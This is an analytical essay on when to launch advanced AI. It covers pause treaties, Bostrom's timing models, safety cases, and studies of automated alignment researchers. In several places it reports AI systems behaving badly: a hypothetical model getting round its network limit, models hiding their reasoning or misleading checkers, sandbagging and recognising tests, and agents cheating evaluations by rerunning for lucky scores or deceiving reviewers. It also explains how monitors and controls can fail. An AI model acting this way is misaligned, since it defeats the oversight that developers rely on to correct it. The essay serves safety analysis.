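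They argue that the alternative to the treaty is worse, because a private company would probably build superintelligence first, which could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in the world. This reply assumes that someone could control superintelligence, which they consider unlikely. For a reader who shares their doubt, loss of control is the stronger reason to accept the treaty. A reader who thinks companies can control such systems has to weigh the power of a few executives against that of two governments, and could reasonably prefer laws that restrain the executives without stopping development.

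### Amodei's reasons for not stopping

In November 2026, Amodei argued that a stop or pause is "infeasible and undesirable" because democracies must not let authoritarian states build AI first, AI has great benefits, and it can be built safely.

The first reason is a strong argument against a halt by Anthropic alone, or against one by the United States alone that outlasts the American lead. It is much weaker against a halt that China joins and that each side can verify. Amodei himself wants the United States to coordinate with China on AI safety while keeping its controls on chip exports. His preferred slowdown also faces a milder version of the same problem. In Gan's model, a leader that advances more slowly than its follower can through its own research eventually falls behind unless it finishes first.

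Countries may not be able to verify a joint halt, but a joint slowdown raises many of the same difficulties. In June 2026 Anthropic said it would spend the coming months working with governments, researchers and rival companies to find out whether a coordinated slowdown was practical, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Governments that could count chips and inspect training runs well enough to enforce a slowdown would have much of what they needed to enforce a halt.

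The benefits of stronger general AI are a good reason not to stop forever. They are a weaker reason to oppose a temporary halt, which would delay them, although people who die in the meantime would never receive them. MIRI's treaty would preserve existing AI services and many specialised uses, so people would lose only what stronger general systems would add. They would gain those extra benefits only if the launch did not end in catastrophe.

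Amodei's third reason also supports waiting, because if safe AI is possible, a developer that waits may eventually be able to build it. Scher and colleagues also expect people to build superintelligence eventually and want them to do so safely. They disagree with Amodei mainly about whether developers can learn enough while they keep building.

Amodei added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. His other two reasons would then be much weaker, because building an uncontrollable system before an authoritarian state did would protect nobody and bring few benefits. But the promise depends on Anthropic's own judgement, and it sets a high bar for stopping. It would not require the leaders of the laboratory in the example to stop if they believed that safe AI was possible in general but had no idea how to make their present model safe.

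### Could a halt last indefinitely?

A permanent halt could fail even if every country joined it in good faith. The computing power needed to train a model of a given ability has been falling about threefold each year, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. If that continued, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take 10^22 in a little over four years. Someone could then secretly train it in about a week on 16 H100 chips. The halt would last only if governments could also slow the research behind this trend.

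Growing stocks of chips would also make cheating faster. In Gan's example, two countries stop building stronger models while their computing power keeps doubling every six months. If the weaker country secretly resumed development at the start of the halt, it would need 12 months to reach the stronger one's level. After two years, it would need only 5.7 months. The stronger country would then have less time to respond, so it would need closer monitoring to deter cheating.

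About 19 months into the halt, the time needed falls to about 6.9 months, and the necessary monitoring then costs more than the agreement is worth. If both countries also commit to safety research that the other can verify, the agreement can last about 25 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to about 32 months, while doubling that cost makes the agreement not worth starting. These figures depend on assumptions about what each country would gain. Even so, they suggest that the AI Futures Project's proposed pause from 2035 to 2040 would need cheap monitoring, slow growth in computing power, or both. MIRI's limits on chip production and design would help slow that growth.

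Governments would also have to keep preferring the halt to the alternatives as leaders changed. Scher and colleagues accept that leaders might one day fear a secret foreign project more than they feared building superintelligence themselves. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* warns that a halt could instead outlast its purpose, with a considerable chance that any pause would become an indefinite ban in practice. It notes that some existing bans may never end unless they become impossible to enforce. MIRI's draft makes an indefinite ban more likely, since either the United States or China could veto any relaxation of the rules.

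### What could a short halt achieve?

A short halt is useful only if people use the time well. In Gan's model, the knowledge gained in a year's halt would reduce the danger from every later AI model by about 40 per cent even if the company gave all its computing power to customers, because researchers can still learn something without it. The reduction would be about 64 per cent if the company continued its usual safety research, and about 89 per cent if it also gave that research the computing power it had used to build stronger models. These percentages assume that the knowledge stays useful for stronger models.

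The halt must also end before a rival catches up, unless the rival stops too. The laboratory in the example has six months and needs four to find the fault, so its engineers have at most two months to decide what to study.

Governments could also use a short halt to prepare. One participant in the discussion of *AI pause will likely backfire* thought a pause would be useful only if governments used it to set up institutions that would reduce the risk after it ended. A few months might be enough to place inspectors in data centres or agree on limits for the restart, but an alignment problem that takes years to solve would still be unsolved when development resumed.

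## What would it take to complete a safe design first?

Safe completion needs enough lead time, research that lowers the risk as time passes, a standard for deciding when the work is finished, and someone in charge who will accept a finding that the work is unfinished.

The laboratory in the example has six months before its rival launches, and its engineers need four of them to find out why the model got round its network limit. That leaves two months to repair the model and test the repair. If each step takes a month, the engineers can make one attempt. If it fails, the leaders face the same choice as before, but with the rival about to launch.

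Extra time helps only if the research makes progress. Engineers who are tracing a known fault may get steadily closer to finding its cause. But if the fault comes from something about training that nobody understands, six more months might not make the launch any safer. The leaders would want early signs of progress, such as engineers being able to predict when the model will misbehave.

### Why is "finished" hard to establish?

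Training a model against a dangerous action may remove the tendency or only hide it. Suppose each round of training removes the tendency one time in ten, hides it from the tests one time in ten, and otherwise leaves it detectable. A laboratory that keeps training until the model passes will end up with a hidden tendency half the time. Allowing more rounds does not help, because the laboratory stops at the first pass, whether or not the tendency is gone. If better tests caught half of the hidden tendencies, that share would fall to a third.

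Tests also have to resemble the work the model will do. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when staff began using a model designed for long tasks, it failed in ways the company's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, and later restored limited access. It found that improving the model's results on these tests also made the model behave more safely in use, and concluded that tests should match real working conditions, including how long the model keeps going.

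OpenAI found the faults by using the model for real work, which is a problem for a developer that wants to hold its system back. The developer could let a few staff use its model under close monitoring, but it would then be accepting some of the risk of internal deployment to learn how large that risk is.

Developers can also read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down while working, which makes cheating easier to catch if the model writes down its intention to cheat. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI has found that monitoring becomes harder as models become more capable, and it wants developers to show, before a model passes a first capability threshold, that they can still monitor it. Unnamed sources told Axios that some advanced internal models have shown signs of concealing their reasoning or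 writing misleading explanations that satisfy the people checking them, according to Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules*. This is weaker evidence than a published measurement would be.

If the trend continues, the laboratory's current model will be easier to check than its successor, so the laboratory has a reason to finish the safety work on this model before training the next one.

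### What does a wrong verdict cost?

Researchers may mistakenly reject an alignment method that would have worked, which delays the benefits of safe AI, or trust one that fails, which could cause a permanent catastrophe. Worley (2019), in *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment*, considers the second error astronomically worse. He concludes that, all else equal, researchers should accept rejecting more methods that would have worked to avoid trusting one that fails.

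The same reasoning applies to a launch. If launching an unsafe model would be L times as bad as needlessly delaying a safe one, the laboratory should launch only when the chance that the model is unsafe is below

1 / (1 + L).

If a catastrophe would be 999 times as bad as a needless delay, the highest acceptable chance that deployment causes one is one in a thousand. A laboratory is far from meeting that limit if a third of the models that pass its tests still have a hidden fault.

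A needless delay is more dangerous when a rival is close. In the earlier example, the rival's launch carries a 60 per cent risk of catastrophe and the first launch ends the race. If holding back gives the rival a 30 per cent chance of launching first, the risk of catastrophe is at least 18 per cent, however safe the laboratory's own later launch would be. The laboratory might therefore reasonably launch now if it thought its model had a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe.

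Worley also assumes that the results of building general AI will cluster around complete success and existential catastrophe, but the incidents of 2026 were neither. If a faulty near-general model would mostly cause damage that people could repair, wrongly judging a model safe would still be worse than wrongly judging it unsafe, but by a smaller margin.

Some questions will remain open however long the engineers work, and Worley advises choosing the assumption that does the least harm if it is wrong. For example, the laboratory may be unable to tell whether its model recognises tests. If the engineers wrongly assume that it does, they waste some effort on disguising the tests, whereas the opposite mistake may lead them to release a model with a hidden fault.

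A strict standard could take a very long time to develop. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, thought that a mature understanding of AI risks "could easily take decades". He recommended that companies adopt rough safety practices early and revise them often, as they do with their products. This approach suits procedures that a company can correct when it notices a problem better than it suits a launch that may be impossible to reverse. The laboratory could start using an imperfect safety standard this month and still refuse to treat meeting it as sufficient reason to launch.

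### How does a safety case work?

A safety case argues that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The practice comes from older safety-critical industries, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). The argument applies only to the stated use, so a case for letting fifty engineers use a model on isolated computers would not justify releasing it to the public. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk, so someone must also decide how much risk is acceptable.

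The argument breaks a broad claim into smaller ones that people can check. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups to assess its models and safeguards. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending a team of six for four months to find out whether models could covertly work against their developer. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the team will assess four claims:

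- Training did not give models a reason to subvert their developer's intentions.
- Demanding tests do not provoke subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- People could detect the reasoning behind it.

The case depends heavily on the claim that people could have noticed subversion. If they could not have, clean results from tests and internal use are weak evidence that there was none. The claim also becomes harder to defend as models become more capable.

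In 2024 Anthropic sketched safety cases for a hypothetical model that might deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities or undermine the systems monitoring it. Low scores from such a model would not prove that it was harmless, so a developer would need other evidence, such as proof that the model could not escape its test environment.

### OpenAI's proposal

Developers usually discuss safety cases as something to complete before deployment. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It had warned in August that developing and testing models internally was becoming riskier. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those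 for aircraft or nuclear plants, because new complexities emerge at each level of AI capability.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the technical safeguards. Developers would look for training tasks that reward cheating and limit how far a model may recognise that it is being tested. Automatic graders would not see the model's written reasoning, because a model that learned to please the grader might stop writing down its intentions. Partly trained models would attack their own test environment so that engineers could find and fix its weaknesses. A live monitor would alert staff and automatically pause a run, and the developer would keep records that nobody could alter.

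Before a run, staff would also set out how it might go wrong, and the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist would have to approve the run. Mowshowitz doubts that all these measures together would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He would also count any attempt at misbehaviour as an incident, even if a safeguard stopped it. In the example, if the repaired model tried to get past its new network limit and failed, that would be an incident, because the repair would have failed even though the limit worked.

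The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they do not determine when a model is safe to deploy. By 18 November OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use or from internal use to customers. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that OpenAI trains its most advanced models without live internet access because "we cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". Isolation and monitoring can justify training a model in a closed environment, but OpenAI would need much better evidence that the model was aligned before giving it wide access.

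### Who can refuse a launch?

A safety case does little good if the person reviewing it has already decided to launch. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group may review the company's decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Anthropic's policy gives its chief executive, its board and an oversight body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust a chance to veto major advances in capability. But the company can change the policy at any time, as Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, so outsiders have to trust its leaders.

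Outside assessors can make unfavourable safety findings harder for a developer to ignore. For instance, METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo will publish its conclusions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. These assessments give the public more information, but OpenAI still decides how to act on them.

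Before testing begins, the laboratory's leaders could write down which results would stop the launch. This would bind them a little, because a failure would be harder to explain away if they had already agreed that it would count.

### What have automated safety researchers achieved?

If AI helps developers build stronger models faster, safety research may need the same help to keep up. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) raised the possibility that language models could help align themselves. Wen, Qiu and colleagues had found in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that AI agents did better than human researchers on one open problem, training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision.

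In August 2026 Anthropic published a broader study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 try to correct ten kinds of failure in small, openly available models.

| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request that a user has disguised |
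| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in material it is processing |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain an advantage |
| Deception | States something it knows to be false when under pressure |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not |
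| Reward hacking | Pursues the measured score instead of what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know |

Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, chose a training method and described it in writing before seeing any results, so it could not invent a justification afterwards. Another copy of Opus 4.8 checked the code for forbidden shortcuts. The agent then trained the model for about half an hour, and a separate program scored it on three to five tests.

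The score on each test was the share of the gap between the model's original result and a perfect result that the method closed. If a model improved from 60 to 80 on a test scored out of 100, the method closed half the gap. The researchers combined these shares with a geometric mean, which is zero if any share is zero, so an agent had to improve the model on every test to score above zero.

The best methods closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, according to Anthropic. They also reduced the failures on tests the agents had never seen and in models up to 4.7 times larger. The evidence is weaker for Anthropic's claim that the methods didn't degrade the models' abilities. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The researchers' check could miss drops of up to about 11 to 13 points, so it could rule out a collapse in ability but not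 a moderate decline.

For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety worked for up to eight hours and submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and took an average of 6.4 hours to do so. However, the people could not test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. On deception, the agents closed an average of 85 per cent of the gap across several runs, while the human ideas averaged 20 per cent. But Anthropic put Claude's best method only 20 per cent ahead of the best human idea.

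The study is good evidence that agents can find useful methods by cheap trial and error when a test can score each attempt. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no clear difference, which suggests that they needed little guidance on problems like these.

### What does success on known failures leave unshown?

Someone must notice a failure and build a test for it before the agents can start work on it. For example, the laboratory's engineers could write tests in which the model has a reason to get round a network limit, and the agents might well find a way to make it do so less often. The engineers would need several different tests, because Chen and colleagues found that methods developed against a single test did not generalise.

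Some dangerous behaviour may appear only when a model works for days, so experiments on it would take much longer than half an hour. Chen and colleagues worry that safety research could then improve more slowly than capability research, which gets quicker feedback. They also did not check whether the improvements survived extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, so a laboratory that repaired its model and then resumed training might have to show again that the repair worked.

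### Can an untrusted system make itself trustworthy?

People who doubt a model's alignment have little reason to trust its work on alignment, since it could sabotage that work or pass its own goals on to its successor.

Chen and colleagues reply that the danger depends on the task. They cite work by Bowkis and others, who argue that automated researchers are most dangerous where people have to judge the results and may miss a mistake. In the August study, a test measured whether the method worked. This is a good answer for failures that a test can measure, but it is less reassuring for finding unknown faults or deciding whether a safety case is sound, the tasks the laboratory would most need help with.

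Another reply is to let a weaker, better understood model align a stronger one. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 try to align an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of ability, Sonnet 5 scored 156 and the early Opus 158. Sonnet tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best closed 65 per cent of the gap to a perfect score in a simulated audit, compared with 72 per cent for the released Opus 4.8. The researchers rejected solutions that made the model more aware of being tested, which reduced the risk that a solution would only hide the model's faults.

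This result is encouraging but limited. Sonnet was almost as capable as the model it was aligning, and it was working towards the same kind of audit that produced the final score. The early Opus had also received some alignment training. A developer that relied on this approach would have to repeat it for each generation. If each step had a 95 per cent chance of preserving alignment, the chance of preserving it through ten steps would be only about 60 per cent.

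Developers can also watch the automated researchers. In the August study, monitors found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 cases, an agent reran the same model hoping for a lucky score. In others, agents copied the test format or tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden method. None of the methods the study reported as successes came from cheating. Anthropic was cautiously optimistic that the monitor had caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 often wrote down what it was doing.

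However, the monitor was also Opus 4.8, so it might miss a fault that both copies share. Chen and colleagues also say their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. Teamwork may add other problems, since researchers at Anthropic have found that teams of AI agents produce more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents. The laboratory's model has already got round one restriction, so its engineers would be safer giving it narrow tasks whose results they can check than asking it whether it is ready for release.

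### Four ways to buy time

The AI Futures Project proposes four ways for the US government to give developers more time. All four would also slow the laboratory's American rivals, so the laboratory could finish its repair with less fear of being overtaken.

The simplest option is a temporary pause on making frontier models more capable, including models that companies use only internally. The government could enforce it by making companies use all their computing power to run existing models for customers, leaving none for training. Companies could still stockpile training data for use after the pause and work out how to run models more efficiently. The rule would also stop the laboratory's engineers from running experiments on their faulty model. An exception for safety research would allow those experiments, but inspectors would then have to distinguish it from capability research.

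The second option is the rule mentioned earlier that sets minimum shares of computing power for customers and for safety research. Auditors with wide access to the companies would check how they used their computing power. To avoid arguments over what counts as safety research, companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. A company that secretly used that share to improve capabilities would then pay the full cost but share the benefit with its competitors.

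Companies could try to get around the customer share by buying training data that an outside firm had generated with their models, or by training on records of customers' conversations. The AI Futures Project would ban both. Because regulators would adjust the shares based on measured capabilities, a company might also make its models do badly on purpose. Auditors could check for this by training a model further on AI research tasks and seeing whether hidden abilities appeared.

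Publication could also make safety research less useful, because a company might keep its best methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them. The results would then be less relevant to its real models. The AI Futures Project would start with a safety share of about 5 per cent and raise it once the rules seemed to be working.

Governments could instead limit which models companies use for AI research. The project suggests allowing only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. The laboratory would then have to wait nine months before using its new model to build a successor, and its engineers need only four months to find the fault. The rule would also delay when AI could sabotage research or align the next model to itself. Compared with fixed shares, it would slow progress more at high capability levels and less at low ones.

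To enforce the limit, auditors would have to look at what a model was doing and decide whether it counted as AI research. If the rule exempted safety work, testing and monitoring, a company could describe its capability research as exempt work. Without exemptions, the company could not use its best model for safety research. The AI Futures Project would like exemptions but would drop them if they made the rule too easy to evade.

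It prefers to cap assessed risk at about 1 per cent a month. Several outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the chance that a company would cause an existential catastrophe over a coming period. The government would combine their estimates and require the company to stay below the cap. The company would then have a reason to withdraw a misbehaving model, pay for better monitoring or choose a safer design that cost more to run.

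Companies might press the assessors for lower estimates, or keep the immediate risk low while neglecting research that would matter only later. A government could press for harsh estimates of a company it disliked, and that pressure would be harder to prove than misreported computing power.

The proposed limit also allows much more risk than other industries do. The US aviation regulator allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. If three AI companies each ran a 1 per cent risk every month, the chance of catastrophe within a year would be about 30 per cent. The AI Futures Project accepts that even this limit could be extremely difficult to meet during very rapid progress.

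Assessors would need to give numerical estimates, which METR's review of AI companies' risks did not include. For the laboratory, they would need to estimate the chance that training had hidden, rather than removed, the model's tendency to get around its limits.

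## How long is it worth waiting?

A developer that has gained some time must decide how much of it to use. Waiting can make the launch safer, but in the meantime people keep dying of ordinary causes and civilisation still faces other dangers.

### The simplest timing model

Suppose launching a system now carries a chance P of catastrophe, and that safety work lowers P at a steady yearly rate L. If L is 0.2, P falls by about 18 per cent of its value each year. People also face a yearly hazard m, the rate at which they lose the chance to benefit from a successful launch. For one person, m is the risk of dying. For civilisation, m is the risk that something else, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, destroys it first.

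The chance of surviving a wait of t years is e^(−mt), so the chance of reaching a good outcome is

e^(−mt) × (1 − P).

For people still alive at time t, waiting lowers the chance of a good outcome at a rate of m × (1 − P) a year, because some who would have survived the launch die before it happens. It also raises that chance at a rate of L × P a year, because the launch becomes safer. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the gain exceeds the loss. The two are equal, and it is time to launch, when

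P = m / (m + L).

In one example, the launch risk starts at 50 per cent and L is 0.2. If people have 40 years left to live on average, m is 1/40, and the best time to launch is after 7.5 years, when the risk has fallen to about 11 per cent. If only threats to civilisation matter, and these amount to 0.1 per cent a year, the best time is after 23 years, when the risk is about 0.5 per cent.

| Years before launch | Launch risk | Chance that a person alive today reaches a good outcome | Chance that civilisation does |
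|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 7.5 | 11% | 74% | 88% |
| 15 | 2.5% | 67% | 96% |
| 23 | 0.5% | 56% | 97% |

Two people could therefore agree on every fact about the laboratory's model and still disagree by 15 years about when to launch it, because one is thinking of people alive today and the other of civilisation.

The model assumes that the developer knows P and L, that safety work never becomes harder, and that a successful launch removes the hazard completely. It assigns no value to the years people live before the launch. It leaves out rivals, who would shorten the wait, and any extra danger from keeping a near-general system at the intermediate stage.

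Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) describes an earlier version by Binder (2021), which weighs state risk against the transition risk of superintelligence. In it, the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard. If the chance of a successful launch rises from 50 to 55 per cent in a year, a proportional improvement of a tenth, waiting is worthwhile at any hazard below roughly 10 per cent a year. A rise from 99 to 99.1 per cent is an improvement of only about a thousandth, so a hazard of 0.1 per cent a year would cancel it. When the risk falls at a steady rate, Binder's condition gives the same answer as the formula above, but it also works when progress is uneven.

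*How do AI timelines affect existential risk* takes a similar view of civilisation's interests, arguing that delay tends to reduce total risk if the risk from AI is high compared with the combined risk from other sources, such as synthetic biology. Under the paper's formula, the risk from AI must also fall during the delay.

### Surgery or Russian roulette?

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to a bypass operation for a heart patient. He thinks this is a better comparison than the one some writers make to Russian roulette, in which a healthy person risks death for no good reason. The heart patient's risk of dying on any one day is small, but it adds up. The operation could kill the patient at once or give them many more years of good health. It may make sense to wait for a more skilful surgeon, but not for too long.

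While a launch is delayed, people keep dying of ordinary causes, about 170,000 of them every day. Bostrom expects that superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing. If a successful launch ended all these deaths immediately, each year of delay would mean about 62 million more deaths, or just under 0.8 per cent of the world's population. For people alive today, a year's wait would then be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of everyone dying in the launch by more than about 0.8 percentage points.

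The laboratory's engineers need four months to find out why their model got round its network limit. About 21 million people will die in that time, a quarter of one per cent of the world's population. If finding the fault would lower the risk of extinction by more than a quarter of a percentage point, waiting would save lives on average, even without counting future generations. The delay itself would cause fewer than 21 million deaths, because a near-general model could not end all deaths on the day of its release.

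Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left without it. With it, everyone would face the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which corresponds to a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

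(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 per cent.

He then allows the developer to wait while safety improves. The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* give the delay that maximises the remaining life expectancy of people alive today:

| Yearly fall in launch risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% | Risk now 99% |
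|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Never launch |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14 years | 36 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 14 years | 16 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2 years |

The best delay is short when safety work is very fast, because the work is soon done, and usually also when it is very slow, because waiting achieves little. Long delays make sense only when the risk is high and safety work progresses steadily at a moderate pace.

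Launching after a short delay can still be dangerous. Under Bostrom's formula, if the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, the developer should launch once the risk reaches about 19 per cent. If it falls by only 1 per cent a year, the developer should launch immediately at any risk below about 69 per cent.

The table probably overstates the harm of waiting. Bostrom assumes that 2.5 per cent of people die each year, which matches an average of 40 years left to live. But his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day implies a rate of about 0.8 per cent, less than a third as high, because most people alive today are young enough to be unlikely to die soon. In the simplest model, using this lower rate would lengthen the best wait from 7.5 years to about 13. The death rate among people alive today will rise as they age, so the best wait for them lies between those two figures.

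### How much is a very long life worth?

The 97 per cent limit holds only if a year of life a thousand years from now counts as much as next year. If people care less about the distant future, they have less reason to risk the life they already have. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 years of life today, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. The longer life expectancy is then worth less than twice what people already have, instead of 35 times as much.

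Bostrom also considers the quality of the extra years and people's attitudes to risk. He points out that few people would toss a coin to decide whether they lived twice as long or died at once. To reflect this, he calculates the value of a life by adjusting its length for quality and discounting, then raising the result to the power 0.74, an exponent taken from health economics research. Each extra year therefore counts for slightly less than the one before.

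His formulas give the following limits for a choice between launching now and never launching:

| Assumptions | Launching now is better if the risk is below |
|---|---|
| All years of life count equally | 97% |
| 3% discount rate | 44% |
| 3% discount rate, life after launch twice as good | 72% |
| The same, with aversion to risk | 61% |

Someone who adopts the second set of assumptions would not accept a 50 per cent risk if safety work could never reduce it. If that work reduced the risk by 1 per cent a year, they would wait about 29 years before launching. Without discounting, they would launch at once at the same rate of risk reduction.

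Bostrom assumes fairly mild risk aversion. A person with these preferences would accept a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of doubling the value of their remaining life and a 40 per cent chance of immediate death. Many people would refuse, and all the delays would be longer for them.

Making life after the launch more valuable has a limited effect on when to launch. Even if that life were infinitely good, it would still make sense to wait as long as the risk was falling fast enough. Without discounting, the risk at which to launch would then be m/(m + L). This is the same as in the simplest model, which therefore describes someone who cares only about reaching life after the launch. Discounting can make such a person more impatient, because that life loses value while they wait. At a discount rate of 3 per cent and with the risk falling by 10 per cent a year, they would launch at a risk of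 about 34 per cent instead of 19 per cent.

### Why hurry first and pause later?

Safety work may go faster once the system exists, because researchers can then test it directly instead of studying only its weaker predecessors. They can watch how it fails and perhaps use it to help with the research. Bostrom calls the resulting burst of progress a "safety windfall". He expects progress to slow as researchers solve the easier problems and move on to harder ones.

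One of his scenarios starts when the system becomes available. With an initial risk of 50 per cent, his assumptions imply the following:

| Stage of the pause | Yearly fall in risk | Risk at the end |
|---|---|---|
| First 3.6 months | 70% | 35% |
| Next year | 25% | 26% |
| Next five years | 5% | 20% |
| Next ten years | 2% | 17% |

In this scenario, the best pause lasts 3.6 months if the initial risk is 5 per cent, 1.3 years if it is 20 or 50 per cent, and 6.3 years if it is 80 per cent or more. These calculations include discounting, risk aversion and a better life after launch.

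Bostrom also considers a developer that can speed up its work before the system exists. Suppose the system is ten years away, the launch risk starts at 50 per cent, and safety work reduces it by 5 per cent a year until the system arrives. If the developer takes the full ten years and then pauses for 1.3 years, the launch risk falls to about 16 per cent. If it builds the system immediately and then pauses for the same time, the risk is about 26 per cent. But at Bostrom's assumed death rate, 22 per cent of the people alive today would die during the extra ten years, so in his model it is better to build the system quickly and then pause before launching it.

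The length of the pause depends heavily on the assumed windfall. The best pauses in this scenario end exactly when one stage of progress gives way to a slower one, so the result of 1.3 years mostly reflects the lengths Bostrom chose for the first two stages. If the risk fell by a steady 5 per cent a year, the best choice in the simplest model would be to wait about eight years and launch at a risk of 33 per cent. Bostrom also assumes a developer that rushed would get the same windfall as one that had spent ten years preparing, but researchers who had already developed better tests might learn far more from their first few months with the system.

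The faults in OpenAI's long-horizon model appeared only in use, which is some evidence for a windfall. This shows that a real system can reveal new problems, but not that researchers can solve them at a rate of 70 per cent a year.

Even with the windfall, a short pause makes sense only if the main harm from waiting is the deaths of people alive today. If the main harm is instead a 0.1 per cent yearly risk to civilisation, the best wait under the same schedule of safety progress is about 78 years, with a launch risk of about 5 per cent.

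Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses up some of its lead. It needs no new regulator, and it ends when a competitor catches up, so it is unlikely to become permanent. On his schedule, the laboratory's six-month lead would be enough to reduce a risk of 50 per cent to about 33 per cent. He worries that pausing too early could make people less willing to pause again when it would do more good. A pause that exempted national security work could also push AI development into the military, where there might be less public oversight.

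A pause could also go on too long because the people in charge keep putting off the launch. Bostrom compares them to a swimmer who has decided to get into cold water but is never ready to do it now. At any given time, the decision may rest with people who are neither very old nor very ill, and who have good reason to wait a few more decades. Agreeing in advance on an acceptable level of risk, instead of a date, would make it easier to tell when a delay no longer had a purpose.

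### What can a safety test add?

So far the developer has known how dangerous its system is. Bostrom also considers one that does not know and has to rely on tests. In his example, the risk of catastrophe is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 per cent, averaging 50 per cent. A system with risk r passes a test with probability 1 − r.

To update on a pass using Bayes' rule, we multiply the probability of each risk level by the chance that such a system would have passed, then rescale the results to add up to 100 per cent. The seven values of 1 − r add up to 3.5. A system with a risk of 1 per cent passes 99 per cent of the time, so the probability of that risk level rises from about 14 per cent to 0.99/3.5, or 28 per cent.

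| True risk | Probability before testing | After one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14% | 28% | 35% |
| 5% | 14% | 27% | 32% |
| 20% | 14% | 23% | 23% |
| 50% | 14% | 14% | 9% |
| 80% | 14% | 6% | 1% |
| 95% | 14% | 1% | Below 0.1% |
| 99% | 14% | 0.3% | Below 0.01% |
| **Average risk** | **50%** | **20%** | **12%** |

Passing both tests reduces the expected risk from 50 per cent to about 12 per cent, although the system itself is no safer. If the system fails the first test, the expected risk rises to about 80 per cent. The tests are good at identifying the most dangerous systems, but they do little to distinguish a risk of 5 per cent from one of 20 per cent.

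In Bostrom's full model, developers keep improving the system and test it again each time they have cut the risk by another fifth. The best plan is then to decide when to launch based on the test results instead of setting a fixed date. In the scenario above, the average wait is 1.4 years if the system's true initial risk is 1 per cent and 8.9 years if it is 99 per cent. Compared with the best fixed date, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 years to about 5 and lowers the average launch risk from 22.9 per cent to 20.6. In a scenario with faster safety progress in the third stage, testing shortens the wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 and slightly raises the risk, but is still better overall because safe systems reach people sooner.

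These benefits depend on dangerous systems failing tests more often than safe ones, which may not be true if a system recognises tests. Suppose there is an even chance that the system recognises tests and passes every time, whatever its true risk. One pass then reduces the expected risk only to about 40 per cent. A second reduces it to 39 per cent, and a third does not reduce it further, because a system that recognises tests would also produce a long run of passes. The laboratory would learn more from a different kind of test than from repeating the same one.

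### Whose lives count?

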